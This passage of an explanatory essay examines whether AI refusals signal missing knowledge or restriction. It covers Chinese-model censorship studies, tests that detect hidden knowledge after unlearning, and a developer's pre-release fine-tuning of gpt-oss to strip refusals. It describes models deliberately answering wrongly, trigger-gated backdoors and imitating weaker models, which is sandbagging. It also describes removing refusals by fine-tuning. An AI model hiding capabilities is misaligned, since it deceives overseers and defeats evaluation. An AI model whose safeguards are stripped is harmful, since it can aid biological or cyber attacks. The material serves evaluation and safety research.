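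When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted short replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know", so these rates alone don't show whether a model was restricted or didn't know the answer.

The researchers therefore made two comparisons. They first asked the same questions in English. If censorship of the Chinese internet had caused the refusals, the models should have refused much less in English, where information about these subjects is plentiful. They refused less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is fair evidence that censorship of the Chinese internet doesn't fully explain the refusals.

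The second comparison used only the 30 least sensitive questions. On these, the Chinese models' refusal rates came much closer to the American ones, so the Chinese models are not just weaker or more cautious in general. But this result is weaker evidence on whether gaps in the training text explain the refusals. Pan and Xu had checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information on these 30 topics. Censored training text would also have covered these topics and lacked the others, which would produce the same pattern.

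Deliberate restriction can create gaps in what a model knows. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to use lawful training data, and Pan and Xu quote a report from the internet regulator that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". ChatGLM, the only Chinese model based on a version released before the rules took effect, refused least. But it also came out of a university, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

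Some individual replies reveal more than the averages. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model that had read very little about him would be likely to invent an answer like this, although Pan and Xu note that filtering can also lead to inaccurate answers. By contrast, DeepSeek's model had very probably learned about the Great Wall, but it refused to give travel advice about one section, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

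Censorship also affects what remains in the training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for long passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

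To test how state-scripted news affects a model, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model almost 80% of the time gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on the scripted news said no and described a "people's democracy".

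American companies' models show a related pattern. Raters judged GPT-4o's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's answers 88.2% of the time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Nobody suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models to favour the Chinese government's positions.

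A model that gives the official line may be repeating what it learned in pretraining rather than suppressing a different account. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a classifier that recognises sanitised Chinese text and found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. Such a classifier can't show whether the bias came from the pretraining text or from later training.

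Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not which facts the models lacked, so their study is only indirect evidence of gaps in the models' knowledge. A gap is most plausible for events that only Chinese-language sources reported, such as a local protest. It is much less plausible for the Tiananmen Square protests, which the English-language press has covered for decades. A gap can hardly explain R1's silence, because R1 stated about nine-tenths of the facts in Casademunt and colleagues' answer key once unrelated examples came before the question.

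### Four tests, and what a negative result proves

An observer can get better evidence than a refusal by testing the model further, but most tests are more informative when they find knowledge than when they don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test detects knowledge in 60% of the cases where a model has it and gives a false alarm in 2% of the cases where it doesn't. If the observer's initial estimate of the probability that the model has the knowledge is 0.90, a positive result raises it to 0.996, but a negative result lowers it only to 0.79. A negative result would lower the estimate further if the test missed fewer of the cases where the model has the knowledge.

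*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) measured how much several tests miss by using small models whose contents were known, GPT-2 Small and a Qwen3 model with about 600 million weights. Kaleem taught them the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving the cities of 48 of those people. In some models this unlearning could change only the upper layers, so the lower layers had to keep the facts. Kaleem compared these models with others that had never learned those 48 people's cities.

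Each score below is the chance that the test gives a higher mark to a randomly chosen fact in a model that is hiding it than to a randomly chosen fact in a model that never learned it. A score of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two models, and 1 means it always can.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Reworded questions | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 |
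| Relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 |

**Consistency across languages and wordings.** Asking the same question in different languages and wordings is the easiest test, and anyone can run it. If a model that can't search the web repeatedly answers a hard-to-guess question correctly, it has the information. Comparing matched requests also helps. Osmonbekov reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, in which ten commercial models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those concerning freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. The model clearly knew how to write a protest flyer, so the difference must come mainly from what it had learned to refuse.

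A model's failure to answer in any language or wording is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In Kaleem's experiment, rewording the questions barely helped to identify which models still had the facts. Even 1,000 failed attempts are not conclusive, because Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a model could recognise internally but never produced in that many tries.

A model that won't state an answer may still pick it from a list. If it does no better than chance, it may not know the answers, or it may be choosing at random to hide what it knows. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers and very rarely fewer than 12. A score that low suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answers, as Chen and colleagues' unlearned model probably had.

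The probabilities behind the answers can reveal the same thing. A model that never learned where an invented person was born should have no tendency to rank the true city below the others. Kaleem found that GPT-2 models unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) gave the true city a log-probability of −33 or −36, compared with −9 in a model that had never learned it. That difference of at least 24 makes the true city more than ten billion times less likely. Some of this was general damage, because the probabilities also fell for people whom no model had learned about, but they fell further for the people whose details had been unlearned. Every unlearned model showed this pattern, including some in which a probe had failed to detect the knowledge. The test needs only output probabilities and a comparison model that never learned the facts.

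Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, combined recognition with a reading of the hidden states. The method copies a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. The researcher gives the model a question with its possible answers and records the hidden state at the end of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the researcher calculates

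w = average of [h(right option) − average h(wrong options)]

where h is the hidden state. For a new question, the option whose hidden state lies furthest along w is the one that the model appears to recognise as correct.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer wrongly on purpose. The method still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% for guessing. It also identified the hidden answers with 85% accuracy in a Gemma model trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and with 63% accuracy in a version trained to imitate a weaker model. Adding w to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, which suggests that the model uses this signal when it answers.

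After unlearning, recognition fell to about the same level as for questions the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto calls this erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger can bring the answer back, but accepts that fine-tuning might. A negative result therefore shows only that the model no longer marks the right option in the hidden states tested, and it doesn't show even that if the model was trained specifically to evade the method.

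A linear probe can be used even when a model refuses to answer, and in Kaleem's experiment it detected facts in the frozen layers well. But it missed knowledge that remained after two standard unlearning methods. For the Qwen model, a probe on the last layer scored 0.50 after representation misdirection (RMU) and 0.57 to 0.62 after NPO, close to the score expected if the facts were gone. The same models then relearned the facts faster than a model that had never known them. A negative probe result therefore shows only that a simple regression can't detect the fact at that point in the network.

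To test relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. As a control, Kaleem retrained copies on people whom no model had learned about, to measure how much of the gain comes from practice. The RMU model scored 0.82 and the NPO models 0.58 to 0.61. The RMU result clearly contradicts the probe. The NPO result is less certain because the difference is small and rests on only 48 people, and the NPO models met Kaleem's target for forgetting only under a looser limit on general damage. Relearning scored lower than probes in the table, but it can detect knowledge that probes miss, so its negative results are more valuable.

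What the result means depends on the baseline. Luo and colleagues use three baselines to test whether a model has lost one of its two languages. A model that still has both languages shows the level to recover. A model that only ever learned the other language shows how quickly a competent model learns the missing one for the first time, and a model with random weights shows how much general competence helps.

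A variation avoids teaching the missing skill at all. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used gradient ascent to make chess models lose the ability to keep the king safe, then resumed training without any examples of a king in check. Within 12 steps, their competence at this skill rose to between 0.81 and 0.91, while models that had never learned it improved by less than 0.03. The training could not have taught the skill directly, so most of it must have survived.

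If a model relearns the knowledge as slowly as a matched model that never had it, that is the best evidence these tests can give that the knowledge is absent, though it applies only to the kinds of retraining tried. Only a model trained on filtered text, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, can serve as the baseline, and few outsiders have a suitable one for a commercial model.

### Developers' tests of versions that don't refuse

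Unlike most users, a developer can train a copy of the model that doesn't refuse and test that copy instead. This matters most before an open-weight release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. They first made an internal version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity, and released none of them.

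The biology results show that a refusal can be a misleading sign of what a model knows. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The model intended for release scored zero because it refused, while the version trained for biology scored above the experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, which the original model rarely refused, even the version trained for biology scored below the experts' 54%.

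The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, all versions failed every task in a set of simulated networks. None of the several other methods tried for bringing out more skill added more than four percentage points. These failures are much better evidence of missing ability than a refusal would be, because the model was trying to do the tasks.

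Not all of the increase in biology scores reflects knowledge already in the weights. Wallace and colleagues attribute it partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability, and the biology version could also search the web. Measuring hidden knowledge alone would require comparing the original with the version that had only stopped refusing, with no web access for either.

The study also provides a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining text by about half. The researchers trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them on biology. o4-mini is another OpenAI model with similar general ability, but its biology data had not been cut. The two did about equally well. Halving the data apparently left no measurable gap in biology performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' much stricter filter did.

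Overall, the modified models performed below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach it in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

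A test like this can still underestimate what a model could do. The researchers note that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the filtered documents might have added more than their method did. The result is therefore an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could have achieved in 2025, and better methods could raise the estimate without any change to the released weights.
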